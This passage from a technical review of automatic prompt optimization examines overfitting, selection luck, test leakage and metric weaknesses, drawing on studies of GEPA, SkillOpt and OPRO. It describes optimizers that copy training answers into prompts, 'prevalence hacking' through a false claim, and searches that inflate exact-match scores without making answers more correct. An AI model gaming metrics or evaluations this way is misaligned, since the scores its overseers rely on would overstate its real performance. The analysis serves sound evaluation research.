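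The other method scores the seed and the current prompt on 64 examples that the search has never used for selection. This takes 128 extra evaluations, a tenth of what a loop with 16 examples uses to score candidates. It removed the average bias and cut the typical (root-mean-square) error of a single estimate from 15.5 points to 5.7. The variance formula gives nearly the same error, √(0.2/64), or 5.6 points. That error is about as large as the average gain in these runs, so 64 examples are enough to show that a reported gain of 30 points is mostly luck, but distinguishing a real gain of 4 points from none takes a few hundred.

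## How much of the gain survives on fresh examples?

OPRO, an early prompt optimizer driven by a language model, did not use a validation set. At each step, it showed the model the 20 best instructions so far, with their scores, and asked for eight new ones. All scores came from one fixed set of training examples. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), the OPRO paper, says it omitted a validation set for simplicity and supports this choice with a trial that split the examples equally into training, validation and test sets. Validation accuracy rose and fell with training accuracy, so the paper argues that overfitting does little harm as long as all instructions overfit by a similar amount. *Learning from Contrastive Prompts* (2024) also omitted a validation set after finding similar curves on two tasks.

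OPRO still overfit on Big-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks, where its training accuracy was often 5 to 20 points higher than its test accuracy. Luck alone could produce a gap that large, because each task had about 50 training examples and a full run of 200 steps scores 1,600 instructions. Under the earlier assumptions for 16 candidates (outcomes change on 20% of examples, and candidates share half the variance), the top-ranked of 1,600 equally good instructions would score about 15 points above its true accuracy. On grade-school math, where OPRO used about 260 training problems, the instruction "Let's do the math!" scored 78.2 in training and 76.3 on the test.

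The curves in OPRO's trial match mostly because the search moves from poor instructions to good ones, which raises both scores. The match is weak evidence that training scores can rank the many similar instructions near the top, from which the search makes its final choice.

Agrawal and colleagues used a validation set for GEPA and measured the gap as the test score minus the best validation score. They found that instructions written by reflecting on failures carried over to test questions better than earlier studies of worked examples had suggested. Their gap is inflation with the sign reversed. Because it compares raw scores, a test set that happens to be harder than the validation set looks like overfitting. Comparing gains over the seed prompt on both sets avoids this problem.

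### GEPA and SkillOpt against a simulated null

Giummarra and colleagues made that comparison for GEPA and SkillOpt with two reasoning models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, which they ran on their own computers. They used MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and a version of HotpotQA that gives the model ten paragraphs, two of which are relevant. Each benchmark had 150 training examples and 100 validation examples, although SkillOpt used only 50 validation examples on MATH-500. The held-out sets had 500 HotpotQA questions and 250 MATH-500 problems. Each search started from a one-line prompt, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the revisions.

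For the DeepSeek runs, they also simulated how large a gain chance alone would produce. They shifted the score differences between the chosen prompt and the seed on each validation example to average zero. They then resampled these differences with random signs to create an imaginary candidate with no real advantage. They generated as many imaginary candidates as the search had scored, kept the best one, and repeated this 20,000 times. The table compares the results with the real gains, in points on the score each search used.

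| DeepSeek run | Validation examples | Candidates | Gain in the search | Chance gain, median | Chance gain, 95th percentile | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 100 | 9 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 4.6 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 100 | 20 | 0.8 | 5.9 | 9.1 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 50 | 20 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 9.8 | 0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 100 | 3 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 4.4 |

SkillOpt and GEPA both gained 6.0 points on MATH-500 during the search, but most of GEPA's gain survived on fresh examples, while almost none of SkillOpt's did. SkillOpt had tried 20 edits on 50 problems, so a gain of 6 points was about what we would expect from chance. GEPA had scored only three candidates on 100 problems, and its gain was larger than 95% of the simulated gains.

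The simulation is a rough guide because it treats candidates as independent. Real candidates share the seed's luck and often revise one another, so the simulated chance gains are probably somewhat too high. A gain below the simulated median can also be partly real. With Qwen, SkillOpt again gained 6.0 points on 50 MATH-500 problems, and this time 3.6 points remained on held-out problems, although this was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the study's eight comparisons.

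SkillOpt is supposed to accept only improvements, but the edit it accepted on HotpotQA led to the 6.2-point loss. The edit added an instruction to include qualifiers in answers, which made many of them longer than the reference answers. The per-question score difference between this prompt and the seed had a standard deviation of 32 points, so the average over 100 questions had a standard error of 3.2 points. An edit that truly lowers the score by 6.2 points therefore has about a 3% chance of looking like an improvement. If all 20 edits were that bad and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 43%.

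HotpotQA probably left little room for real improvement. A prompt that Giummarra and colleagues wrote by hand scored 2.1 points lower than the one-line seed with DeepSeek and 2.4 points lower with Qwen. In a pilot that started from a hand-tuned prompt, GEPA returned the starting prompt and SkillOpt rejected all 20 edits. GEPA also returned the seed in the main Qwen run, so its gain was zero on both sets. MATH-500 left more room. GEPA raised held-out accuracy by 5.6 points with DeepSeek and 7.6 with Qwen, though much of the DeepSeek gain came from the form of the answers rather than better mathematics.

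Each result in the table comes from a single search. There are enough held-out questions to measure a given prompt's score fairly precisely, but another search might have chosen a different prompt. Giummarra and colleagues ran the Qwen experiments twice, and three of the four searches produced different prompts the second time. On HotpotQA, the skill document from SkillOpt's first run lowered the score on held-out questions by 0.3 points, while the one from its second run lowered it by 3.2.

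### When the seed's score is too low

That second SkillOpt run had the largest reversal in the study, because its one accepted edit had gained 15.6 points on the selection set. It looks like an extreme case of overfitting, but the four underlying scores suggest something else:

| Qwen, HotpotQA | Selection set | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 62.0 | 82.2 |
| SkillOpt's skill document | 77.6 | 78.9 |

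The optimized document scored about the same on both sets, so the overstatement of 18.8 points came entirely from the seed, which scored 20 points lower on the selection set than on the held-out questions. With 100 questions, the standard error of such a score is only about 3.3 points, so bad luck is very unlikely to explain the gap. The selection questions don't seem to have been much harder either, since DeepSeek's seed prompt scored 83.0 on them and 84.6 on the held-out questions, using the mixed score from the GEPA runs. Something probably lowered the seed's score during the search itself, such as failed calls that counted as wrong answers. The held-out loss is still real, but the 15.6-point gain is poor evidence of how much a search can overfit.

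Singh (2026), in *MAGE*, ran a new implementation of GEPA with GPT-4o-mini on hard arithmetic problems, using 30 training examples and 50 test examples. Over five runs, the optimized prompts averaged 34.0% on the test set, compared with 62.4% for the seed prompt. Singh attributes the 28-point drop to overfitting on the small training set.

If that were the cause, the optimized prompt should have done very well on the training examples. In the run for which Singh gives the training scores, it reached only 40.0%. The seed scored 33.3% on the same examples, 29 points below its test score of 62.4%. With 30 examples, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in a thousand. Either the training problems were much harder than the test problems, or the search and the test graded answers differently.

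Other details also make the cause uncertain. Singh describes no separate validation set, and notes that one recurring training score, 41.7%, is impossible with 30 right-or-wrong examples. On a logic benchmark with the same numbers of examples, GEPA's prompts scored 79.2%, the same as the seed. The test scores therefore don't show that GEPA loses 28 points to overfitting when it has 30 examples. They support Singh's advice to try good fixed prompts before optimizing, because a hand-written prompt with step-by-step reasoning scored 70.0%.

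### Seventeen edited prompts

Mitra and Mahmud (2026) used a broader sample in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, optimizing prompts for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini on five benchmarks. GPT-5 wrote up to three revisions per run. The tasks were classifying statements as hearsay under US law, answering exam questions in six subjects (MMLU), following precise instructions (IFBench), solving competition math problems (AIME), and removing private details from requests (PUPA). Validation sets had 14 to 32 examples, and test sets had 30 to 66.

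In Mitra and Mahmud's experiments, 17 of 19 runs returned an edited prompt. These prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the validation sets and 5.2 on the test sets, so about 66% of the gain survived. (They also give this figure as 61% in places, but their averages imply 66%.) In the 12 runs where validation accuracy rose, test accuracy rose in nine and fell in three.

The 66% depends heavily on two runs. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the prompts for PUPA and IFBench gained 26.3 and 23.8 points on the test, more than they had gained in validation. Without those two runs, the average gain is 6.4 points in validation and 2.5 on the test, and the surviving share drops to about 40%. The three reversals are weak evidence of harm, because each of those prompts got only one fewer test example right.

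Selection luck may not be the main reason for the gap between the average validation and test gains. In eight of the 17 runs, Mitra and Mahmud returned the last revision instead of the one with the best validation score. Those prompts gained 7.8 points on validation and 3.4 on the test. The other nine prompts, which had the best validation scores in their runs, gained 8.0 and 6.7. If picking the best score caused most of the overstatement, the second group should have had the larger gap. The groups are small and cover different tasks, so this comparison isn't conclusive. But GPT-5 also saw the validation examples whose outcomes had changed after the previous revision, so it could fit the prompt to them even without selection by score.

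### Fixed and broken examples

Mitra and Mahmud were mainly interested in the individual fixes and breaks behind each change in accuracy. They call the sum of the two churn. The table gives their test results, with the MMLU subjects combined.

| Task and model | Validation gain | Test gain | Fixed | Broken | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay, GPT-4o-mini | 12.0 | −2.0 | 8 | 9 | 49 |
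| Hearsay, GPT-4.1 Mini | 20.0 | 2.0 | 7 | 6 | 49 |
| AIME, GPT-4.1 Mini | 6.2 | −3.3 | 3 | 4 | 30 |
| IFBench, GPT-4o-mini | 15.8 | 4.8 | 6 | 4 | 42 |
| IFBench, GPT-4.1 Mini | 14.3 | 23.8 | 12 | 2 | 42 |
| PUPA, GPT-4o-mini | 13.3 | 10.5 | 7 | 3 | 38 |
| PUPA, GPT-4.1 Mini | 23.3 | 26.3 | 10 | 0 | 38 |
| MMLU, GPT-4o-mini | 5.5 | 2.0 | 31 | 23 | 393 |
| MMLU, GPT-4.1 Mini | −0.7 | 2.3 | 17 | 8 | 393 |

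In the hearsay task with GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, the seed prompt was only an instruction to decide whether a statement is hearsay. GPT-5 replaced it with a six-step procedure that includes checking whether someone made the statement out of court and what the evidence is supposed to prove. Validation accuracy rose from 76% to 96%. On the test set, the new prompt fixed seven answers and broke six, so accuracy was almost unchanged even though more than a quarter of the answers were different.

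Churn, as a share of the examples, is the q in the variance formula for a measured gain. In these tests, q was about 0.3 for hearsay and between 0.06 and 0.14 for MMLU. With q at 0.3 and 25 validation examples, the standard error of a measured gain is 11 points, so a gain of 20 points is less than two standard errors from zero. A given net gain is also more convincing when churn is low. If fixes and breaks were equally likely, twelve fixes and two breaks on IFBench would be a rare result (about 1 in 150), while seven fixes and six breaks would be ordinary.

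Some outcomes change even when the prompt doesn't, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. This effect seems to have been small here. When Mitra and Mahmud ran an unchanged prompt twice on the 42 IFBench questions with GPT-4o-mini, one outcome changed, compared with ten after the main run's revisions. On 30 AIME problems, two runs with an unchanged prompt produced four correct answers and then three.

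They also tested whether telling the optimizer which examples it had fixed and broken would help. They repeated the last two revisions of the hearsay run with GPT-4o-mini ten times, five with this information and five without. The information reduced churn from 5.2 to 3.1 of the 25 training examples per revision, but did not improve the final prompts. Validation accuracy rose by 4.8 points with the information and 2.4 without it, while test accuracy fell by 5.3 points with it and 5.7 without. These repeated drops in test accuracy are better evidence of a real reversal than any of the single-example losses, although all ten runs began with the same first revision and used the same 49 test examples.

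### Two prompts that tied on 24 examples

Small validation sets can also fail to separate a helpful prompt from a harmful one. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) optimized the prompts of a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert, three AI agents that debate whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. One search rewrote the skeptic's prompt first, and another rewrote the domain expert's first. Both resulting systems judged 16 of 24 development examples correctly, one more than the original system.

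On 120 held-out examples, the first system scored 59.2%, the second 50.8% and the original 53.3%. The two systems that had tied were now more than 8 points apart, and the second was worse than the original. Ties like this are not surprising. If two prompts truly differ by 8 points and give different outcomes on 15% of examples, the better one will tie or score lower on a set of 24 examples about a fifth of the time.

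The held-out scores are noisy too. Repeated runs of the original system differed by about 3.3 points. The better system fixed seven held-out examples and broke none, which is significant on its own (p = 0.016) but not after correcting for the seven alternatives Ji tested (p = 0.11). A second set of 120 examples gave a similar gain of 5.0 points, so the improvement is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

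### Can a short prompt fit noise?

There is a theoretical argument that prompts should overfit very little. Few short texts are sensible prompts for a given task, so a search has few chances to find one that happens to fit the noise in its examples. PAC-Bayes bounds, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", turn this idea into a guarantee. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, start from a standard bound that, for a search returning a single prompt p, becomes

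R(p) ≤ R̂(p) + √( [ln(1/P(p)) + ln(m/δ)] / 2m )

R(p) is the prompt's true error rate, and R̂(p) is its error rate on the m examples used to score it. δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, so δ = 0.1 gives 90% confidence. The prior, P, assigns a probability to every possible prompt before anyone looks at the scored examples. A language model can serve as the prior because it assigns a probability to any text, with higher probabilities for short, natural sentences. The term ln(1/P(p)) therefore measures how surprising the prompt is.

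For a single prompt chosen in advance, the probability that m independent examples make its error rate look too low by more than ε is at most e^(−2mε²). To cover every prompt a search might return, one divides the permitted failure probability δ among all prompts in proportion to P. A prompt with a smaller share needs a wider margin, so the margin is small for a plausible prompt and wide for a strange or long one.

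Madras and colleagues tested this on a dataset of online comments, with Gemini 2.0 Flash deciding whether each comment was hate speech. They used a related bound that is tighter when the measured error is near zero. An optimizer searched for the prompt with the lowest bound, or in one run, the highest accuracy. When the language model assigned the prior probabilities, it conditioned on either no text, a sentence describing the task, or a longer text fitted to successful prompts from an earlier search.

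| Prompt | Search minimized | Text behind the prior | Measured error | Test error | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Does this input contain hate speech?" | none, written by hand | task description | 17.5% | 14.5% | 150% |
| A 30-word definition of hate speech | error | task description | 8.7% | 14.1% | 163% |
| "Is this message hateful or discriminatory?" | bound | none | 13.3% | 14.9% | 88% |
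| "Is this hate speech?" | bound | task description | 13.1% | 11.2% | 47% |
| "Does this statement contain hate speech? (Yes/No)" | bound | fitted to earlier prompts | 13.3% | 10.4% | 70% |

The results fit the theory. The longest prompt had the lowest search error, but its test error was 5.4 points higher. "Is this hate speech?" had a higher search error, and its test error was slightly lower than its search error. But the 95% confidence intervals of all the test errors overlap, so the experiment can't show that shorter prompts are better. The best bound is also weak, since it guarantees only that the error is below 47%, while the test error was 11%.

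More examples would make the bound much tighter. The prior probability of "Is this hate speech?" was about 1 in 36 million, so ln(1/P(p)) was 17.4. For the 30-word prompt, this term was 83.3. With 250 examples, the standard formula at 90% confidence adds 22 points to the measured error of the short prompt and 43 points to that of the longer one. With 10,000 examples, it adds 4 and 7 points. Akinwande and colleagues, whose earlier work Madras and colleagues extend, obtained bounds within a few points of the true error by using datasets of about that size.

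The guarantee weakens quickly as prompts get longer. If each word adds as much to ln(1/P(p)) as in the 30-word prompt, the total for a 500-word page like the ones GEPA writes is about 1,400. Bringing the margin down to 10 points would then take about 70,000 examples. A prompt that quotes details from particular examples would need even more, because a prior chosen without those examples gives such details very little probability. The guarantee therefore can't rule out overfitting in long prompts, though this doesn't prove that they overfit.

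The bound covers all prompts at once, so it still holds if an adaptive search tries thousands of candidates on the same examples and uses each result to choose the next. But the prior must not depend on the scored examples. If the validation examples are separate from the training set, the prior can be the probability that the optimizer model assigns to a prompt after reading failures on the training set. This would give a long prompt a much higher prior probability. In GEPA, this prior works only for the first revision, because later proposals depend on validation scores.

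The experiment by Madras and colleagues doesn't fully meet these assumptions either. Their optimizer tested promising prompts on more examples, so m depended on the scores, whereas the formula assumes m is fixed in advance. The prior fitted to earlier prompts is valid only if the earlier search used different examples.

The bound is also compatible with all the overfitting measured in experiments. With 16 examples and 90% confidence, it allows 40 points of inflation even for a prompt with a prior probability of 1, far more than Hu and Tang measured in their rewriting loops. A separate test set gives a much stronger guarantee for the same number of examples. If 250 examples are kept out of the search, the error measured on them understates the true error by at most 7 points with 90% confidence, regardless of the prompt's length or how many candidates the search tried.

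## Do optimized prompts memorize their training examples?

An optimizer that sees failed questions with their correct answers may add a general rule to the prompt, or it may add the answers themselves. For example, if a training question asks when a central bank changed a policy, adding the date to the prompt will correct that answer but won't help with most other questions.

Memorization raises a prompt's score on the training set, whose answers the optimizer has read, and it can happen with a single candidate prompt. Selection luck instead inflates the validation score, and the selected prompt needn't contain anything about the validation questions. Copied training answers can't do much for the validation score if the two sets have nothing in common, but if the same set is used for both training and validation, memorization and luck inflate the same score. Adding examples to that shared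 set reduces the luck but gives the optimizer more answers to copy.

### An answer key in a research agent's prompt

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, used GEPA to optimize the prompts of an agent that searches a fixed collection of news articles and writes a report with citations. The agent has two prompts, one for an orchestrator that plans and writes the report and one for a researcher that searches the articles. GPT-5.4 ran the agent and GPT-5.5 rewrote the prompts. Lumer and colleagues grouped the questions by source article and kept each group in a single set, which gave them 24 training questions on 12 topics, 24 validation questions on 12 other topics, and 500 test questions on another 254 topics.

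A report with a wrong answer scores 0. Otherwise, its score is a weighted average of four checks on the citations: whether the links work, whether the cited pages are relevant, whether they support the claims, and whether the numbering is correct. LLM judges check relevance and support. The optimizer received comments on each kind of fault. These comments seem to have helped, since searches that received only a single number did worse on new questions.

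GEPA added six candidates to the pool in 240 runs of the agent. The table counts the words of both prompts together.

| Candidate | Revised from | Validation score | Words | Share taken up by the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (seed) | – | 0.672 | 1,069 | 0% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.725 | 1,754 | 24% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.795 | 2,535 | 40% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.867 | 3,068 | 40% |
| 4 (returned) | 2 | 0.874 | 3,611 | 48% |
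| 5 | 4 | 0.805 | 4,039 | 59% |
| 6 | 4 | 0.840 | 4,336 | 50% |

The answer key consisted of sections with titles such as "Known Benchmark Facts", which paired training questions with their answers and the addresses of the source pages. It appeared in the first revision and kept growing. GEPA's first check may have helped the key get into the prompt, because it reuses the training questions the optimizer has just read. After that, the key could stay as long as it didn't lower the validation score.

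The returned prompt gained 0.202 on the validation set but only 0.079 on the test set, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.051 to 0.107. The answer key in the prompt probably doesn't explain the difference, because it listed training answers and the validation questions were about other topics. The key's share of the prompt and the validation score did rise together (their correlation was 0.83), but this could be because the same revisions also added useful rules, such as putting the answer first, attaching one citation to each claim, and checking that the cited page supports the claim.

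### Did the key help on its own questions?

Lumer and colleagues also ran the seed and the returned prompt on the 24 training questions, where the answer key was most likely to help. The gain was 0.090, about the same as on the test set, and the agent answered 92% of the questions correctly with either prompt. The gain was 0.089 on the half of the questions from topics whose answers appeared word for word in the prompt, and 0.090 on the other half. Some entries in the key didn't match the reference answers.

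Lumer and colleagues conclude that the answer key earned no reward. They are probably right, but a gain measured on 24 questions is imprecise. On the test set, the per-question change in score had a standard deviation of about 0.32, which implies a standard error of about 0.065 for 24 questions. The true gain on the training questions could therefore be anywhere from about −0.04 to 0.22, a range that includes the validation gain. The unchanged share of correct answers is stronger evidence, because an answer key should mainly increase that share.

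They also wrote 96 new questions on the 12 training topics. The gain was 0.071 on the topics with copied answers and 0.154 on the others. They take this as a sign that the key slightly lowered performance, but the difference is only about 1.3 standard errors, so it could easily be chance.

Selection luck and the seed's low validation score can together account for most of the gap between the validation and test gains. If six equally good candidates share half of their noise, the best of them will appear to gain about 0.06 on 24 questions. The seed also scored 0.03 lower on the validation set than on the test set, which inflated every candidate's validation gain. These two effects explain about 0.09 of the 0.123 gap, and the rest is well within the noise.

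Two repeat runs gained 0.290 and 0.147 on the validation set and 0.130 and 0.112 on the test set. The test gains were statistically significant in all three runs. The validation gain exceeded the test gain by between 0.034 and 0.160. Lumer and colleagues treat this spread as direct evidence against memorization, arguing that memorized text should contribute a stable amount. That argument is weak because each run returned a different prompt, possibly with a different key. Still, a standard error of 0.065 would produce a spread of about this size.

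GEPA produced the last two candidates by revising candidate 4. They were the longest, and both scored lower than candidate 4. Lumer and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive length. However, candidate 4's validation score was 0.093 higher than its test score, so an equally good revision without the same luck would also have scored lower. Since the researchers ran only the seed and candidate 4 on the test set, it isn't clear whether the extra text did any harm.

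### The rules without the key

Lumer and colleagues deleted the answer key and two citation examples that contained answers from the optimized prompt to find out how much the rules achieved on their own. They call the result a hand-written recipe, but it is the optimizer's text with parts removed, so it can't show that a person would have come up with the same rules without the search.

On 100 test questions, the seed prompt scored 0.684, the rules alone 0.731 and the full prompt 0.767. The rules alone recovered 0.047 of the 0.083 gain, or about 57%. The 95% interval for the 0.047 runs from −0.011 to 0.106, so the rules may have contributed none of the gain or all of it.

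Removing the deleted text should not have lowered the score if that text was useless on new topics. The full prompt's 0.036 advantage may be due to chance, since its interval also includes zero. Or the deleted passages may have helped by showing the agent what a precise, well-sourced answer looks like, even though their facts were irrelevant.

### What happens when test examples leak

In a small diagnostic by Mitra and Mahmud, memorization seems to have raised the test score greatly. They ran an earlier version of their optimizer on the hearsay task, with 30 training examples, 64 test examples and two rounds of revision. The number of correct test answers rose from 44 to 47 (73.4%) when they kept the test examples out of the search, and to 61 (95.3%) when they gave those examples to the optimizer as feedback.

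The leak added 14 correct answers on 64 examples, or 22 points, which is too large a gain to explain by luck in choosing between two revisions. If 30% of outcomes change, the better of two equally good revisions gains less than 4 points by luck. Nearly all of the extra gain must have come from what the optimizer read. Mitra and Mahmud report only the scores for this diagnostic, so the prompt may have contained copied answers or narrow rules written to fit those cases. They also ran each condition only once, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

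Mitra and Mahmud point out a leak like this in Trace2Policy, an earlier system tested on the same task, which used errors on held-out examples in one round of refinement.

In their main experiments, Mitra and Mahmud held out the test examples and told the optimizer not to reuse any example it had seen, even with the names changed. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) describes a similar rule that any examples in the prompt must be invented. To check for copying, Mitra and Mahmud searched their 19 final prompts for eight-word sequences from the benchmark files. Sixteen contained none, and the other three contained only a common mathematical phrase or a pattern of true-or-false answer options.

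This search for copied text can't find paraphrases, or rules that apply to only one or two cases. It found no copied text in the six-step hearsay procedure, yet that prompt's large validation gain almost vanished on the test set. Most of a prompt's gain can therefore be specific to the examples used to optimize it, even if the prompt copies none of their text.

### When copied answers pay

The value of copied content depends mainly on how often it applies and how badly the model does without it. Let f be the share of scored questions that the copied content covers. Let a be the average score on those questions without it and b the average score with it. The added text may also distract the model and lower the score on the remaining questions by an average of d. The change in the overall score is then

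f(b − a) − (1 − f)d

On the research agent's validation and test sets, f was close to zero. It was much larger on the training questions, but the agent already answered 92% of those correctly. Reports with correct answers earned about 0.76 on average, so correcting the other 8% with a perfect key would have added only about 0.06 to the average score. The key also listed source pages, which could have improved the citations. But the metric averages over all the citations in a report, so knowing one good page in advance probably made little difference.

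In the hearsay diagnostic, the optimizer read every scored question, so f could be as high as 1. With the seed prompt, the model got 31% of the questions wrong, and each correction earned full credit. Copied answers or narrow rules could therefore raise the score by as much as 31 points, and the leaked run gained 27.

Copied content can also help with new questions. Suppose a tenth of the billing company's customers ask about the late fee, and half the answers they get with the seed prompt are wrong. Writing the fee into the prompt then raises accuracy on new questions by 5 percentage points, although the prompt will produce wrong answers if the fee changes. Lumer and colleagues expect optimizers to copy more, and to gain more by it, in narrow fields where the same names and facts keep coming up.

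Sometimes the training tasks are the only ones that matter, as when Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to write fast code for a fixed list of tasks. Copying details from those tasks into the prompt could only help, but most of the improvement still seems to have come from general advice. On one type of AMD chip, GPT-4o's programs used 4.3% of the vector-processing capacity on average without GEPA and 30.5% with it. With a single prompt from the search used for every task, they reached 26.9%.

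Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, used GEPA to optimize an agent on difficult tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of work done in a computer terminal. GEPA expanded the prompt from 5 lines to 103 and organized the added text as lessons for particular named tasks. The agent's pass rate on the original tasks rose from 62.5% to 70.8%. When they later added new tasks, the optimized agent passed 54.5% of the combined set, compared with 56.8% for the unoptimized agent.

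Wang and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the first set of tasks. The text of the prompt supports that, but the scores provide very little evidence. The percentages match 12 tasks in the first set and 22 in the combined set, with two attempts at each, which would make the gain two attempts out of 24 and the loss one out of 44. Wang and colleagues work for RELAI, whose optimizer performed best in the comparison.

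### What "prompt-level overfitting" means

Lumer and colleagues call their answer key a textbook case of "prompt-level overfitting", by which they mean that the optimizer copies training values into the prompt instead of learning a general rule. They cite Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, for this idea. Fu and colleagues, however, write about "prompt distributional overfitting", which they define by the gap

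Δ(p; D′) = L(p on D′) − L(p on the training data)

where L is the average loss and D′ is a distribution that differs from the training data, such as a harder version of the task. A prompt overfits in this sense if the search lowers its training loss while widening the gap. It may still do well on new examples like those it was optimized on.

Fu and colleagues give an example from an object-counting task. A rule to list every item before counting applies to almost any question, while a rule to count tomatoes as vegetables applies to very few. A prompt full of rules like the second may fail on other kinds of questions, even though such rules aren't copied answers. An answer key that doesn't change any score, however, doesn't widen the gap, so it isn't overfitting by this definition.

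Fu and colleagues credit their term to *Self-regulating Prompts* (2023), which is about prompts for CLIP, a model that relates images to text. Those prompts include learned numerical vectors, which people can't read or search for copied answers. "Memorization" is a clearer name for what Lumer and colleagues found.

### Training on wrong answers

Copied answers show that an optimizer has read the labels (the correct answers supplied with the examples), but not that the labels improved the prompt. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether correct labels help by supplying wrong ones. In the optimizers it studies, a language model criticizes an answer, turns the criticism into advice about the prompt, and then rewrites the prompt. Developers often compare this advice to a gradient, the numerical signal used to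 train neural networks. If the comparison is accurate, training on wrong answers should produce worse prompts.

Melcer and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 30 training examples for each of three tasks. For GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, they marked the option after the correct one as the answer. For Web of Lies, puzzles about who is telling the truth, they generated random answers. For arithmetic with invented operations, they added a random whole number between −10 and 10 to the correct result. Each question kept the same false answer throughout. For each condition, they ran 30 searches in which every rewrite replaced the previous prompt and five that used a validation set to choose among three rewrites.

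The wrong answers caused no statistically significant loss of test accuracy on any task. Leaving the answers out lowered accuracy only on Web of Lies, and only without validation. The model tended to give up on those puzzles and answer "unknown", so even a false answer may have helped by showing that they usually have a definite solution.

The examples were still useful. Asking the model to improve the prompt without examples raised accuracy on GPQA and arithmetic, but searches with examples did better on arithmetic and Web of Lies. Much of the useful information therefore seems to have come from the questions and the model's own attempts.

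Melcer and colleagues also let some searches make ten passes over the training set. When the training answers were correct, training accuracy was about the same after ten passes as after one. When they were false, the prompts never led the model to reproduce them. An optimizer that memorized its examples would have improved in both cases.

They suggest that the optimizers mostly learned how to approach a task, for instance by reasoning in steps, keeping within the length limit and not settling for "unknown" too soon. One of the best prompts for Web of Lies included the false claim that every puzzle has a definite answer. The claim came from a language model that had graded a puzzle incorrectly, but it raised test accuracy because "unknown" is rarely correct in this dataset. Melcer and colleagues call this "prevalence hacking". The prompt contained no answers to particular questions but relied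 on how often each kind of answer occurs, so it works on any test set with the same mix of answers and would fail on one with many unsolvable puzzles.

These results don't prove that labels are irrelevant. With 30 searches per condition, each comparison had a 79% chance of detecting a large effect (0.8 standard deviations), so it could have missed smaller losses. With five searches per condition, the chance was only 12%.

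The optimizers in this study also copied much less than the one that rewrote the research agent's prompts, probably partly because the types of question differed. A product name or a date fits on one line and looks like useful knowledge, but the answer to a logic puzzle is useless without the puzzle. GPT-5.5 is also much newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and may write more detail into a prompt.

Labels can also affect a search when the optimizer uses them to choose between prompts. Melcer and colleagues ran searches with false training answers and either correct or false validation answers. False validation answers lowered accuracy on arithmetic with one of the two types of optimizer they tested (p = 0.024). This was the only such result in six comparisons, each with five searches per condition, so it is at most weak evidence that correct labels matter more for choosing a prompt than for writing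 one.

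## How does prompt search exploit rule-based metrics and faulty labels?

In the billing example, 3 of the 20 points disappeared because the LLM judge and the experts disagreed about which answers were better. A rule-based metric can cause the same kind of loss. A rule takes little compute and always gives the same answer the same score, but it compares text rather than meaning, and it depends on reference answers that may be wrong.

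### Exact match, token F1 and overlap thresholds

Exact match normalizes an answer and its references before comparing them. The usual normalization comes from SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia passages, and ignores capital letters, punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". One SQuAD question asks whose army liberated Warsaw in 1806, and the reference answer is "Napoleon's". Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) point out in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* that the answer "Napoleon" scores 0 because normalization turns the reference into "napoleons". Normalization can also erase a difference that matters. On the clinical nutrition questions in *IndoNutriQA* (2026), it deletes the "A" from "vitamin A", so the answer "vitamin" gets full credit.

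Token F1 gives partial credit for shared tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If P is the share of the answer's tokens that appear in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's tokens that appear in the answer, then

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

Another SQuAD question asks about the relationship between NP and co-NP, two classes of computational problems. The reference is "NP is not equal to co-NP". The answer "P is not equal to NP" is wrong, but five of its six words match words in the reference, so precision and recall are both 5/6 and F1 is 0.83.

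Some systems turn word overlap into a pass or a fail. A common measure is Jaccard overlap, the number of distinct words that two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose the threshold is 0.50 and a lawyer has flagged a sentence of 20 different words, 8 of which contain the violation. An extract with only those 8 words scores 8/20, or 0.40, and fails, while an extract with the other 12 words scores 0.60 and passes even though it omits the violation.

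Exact match often rejects good answers. In a study by Bulian and colleagues, raters compared older models' non-matching answers with SQuAD's reference answers and judged 55% of the pairs equivalent. When *SQuAD* (2016) scored one person's answers against other people's, exact match was only 77.0%, mostly because one person included a phrase that another left out.

The gap remains large for recent models. *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 10,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0, about half of them labeled unanswerable from the passage. The model scored 85.2 on exact match. The score rose to 92.8 when an LLM judge compared the failed answers with the references, and to 98.0 when the judge checked them against the passage instead. The judge may be too lenient, since it accepted more than 90% of the answers that Claude and Gemini gave to questions labeled unanswerable.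 Still, the figures suggest that a prompt search could raise exact match by roughly 8 to 13 points without making any answer more correct.

Training the model itself can exploit the same gap. Fine-tuning raised Llama 3 8B's score from 56.9 to 90.9, above that of Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model. Much of what it learned was probably how SQuAD's annotators word their answers and which questions they mark as unanswerable.

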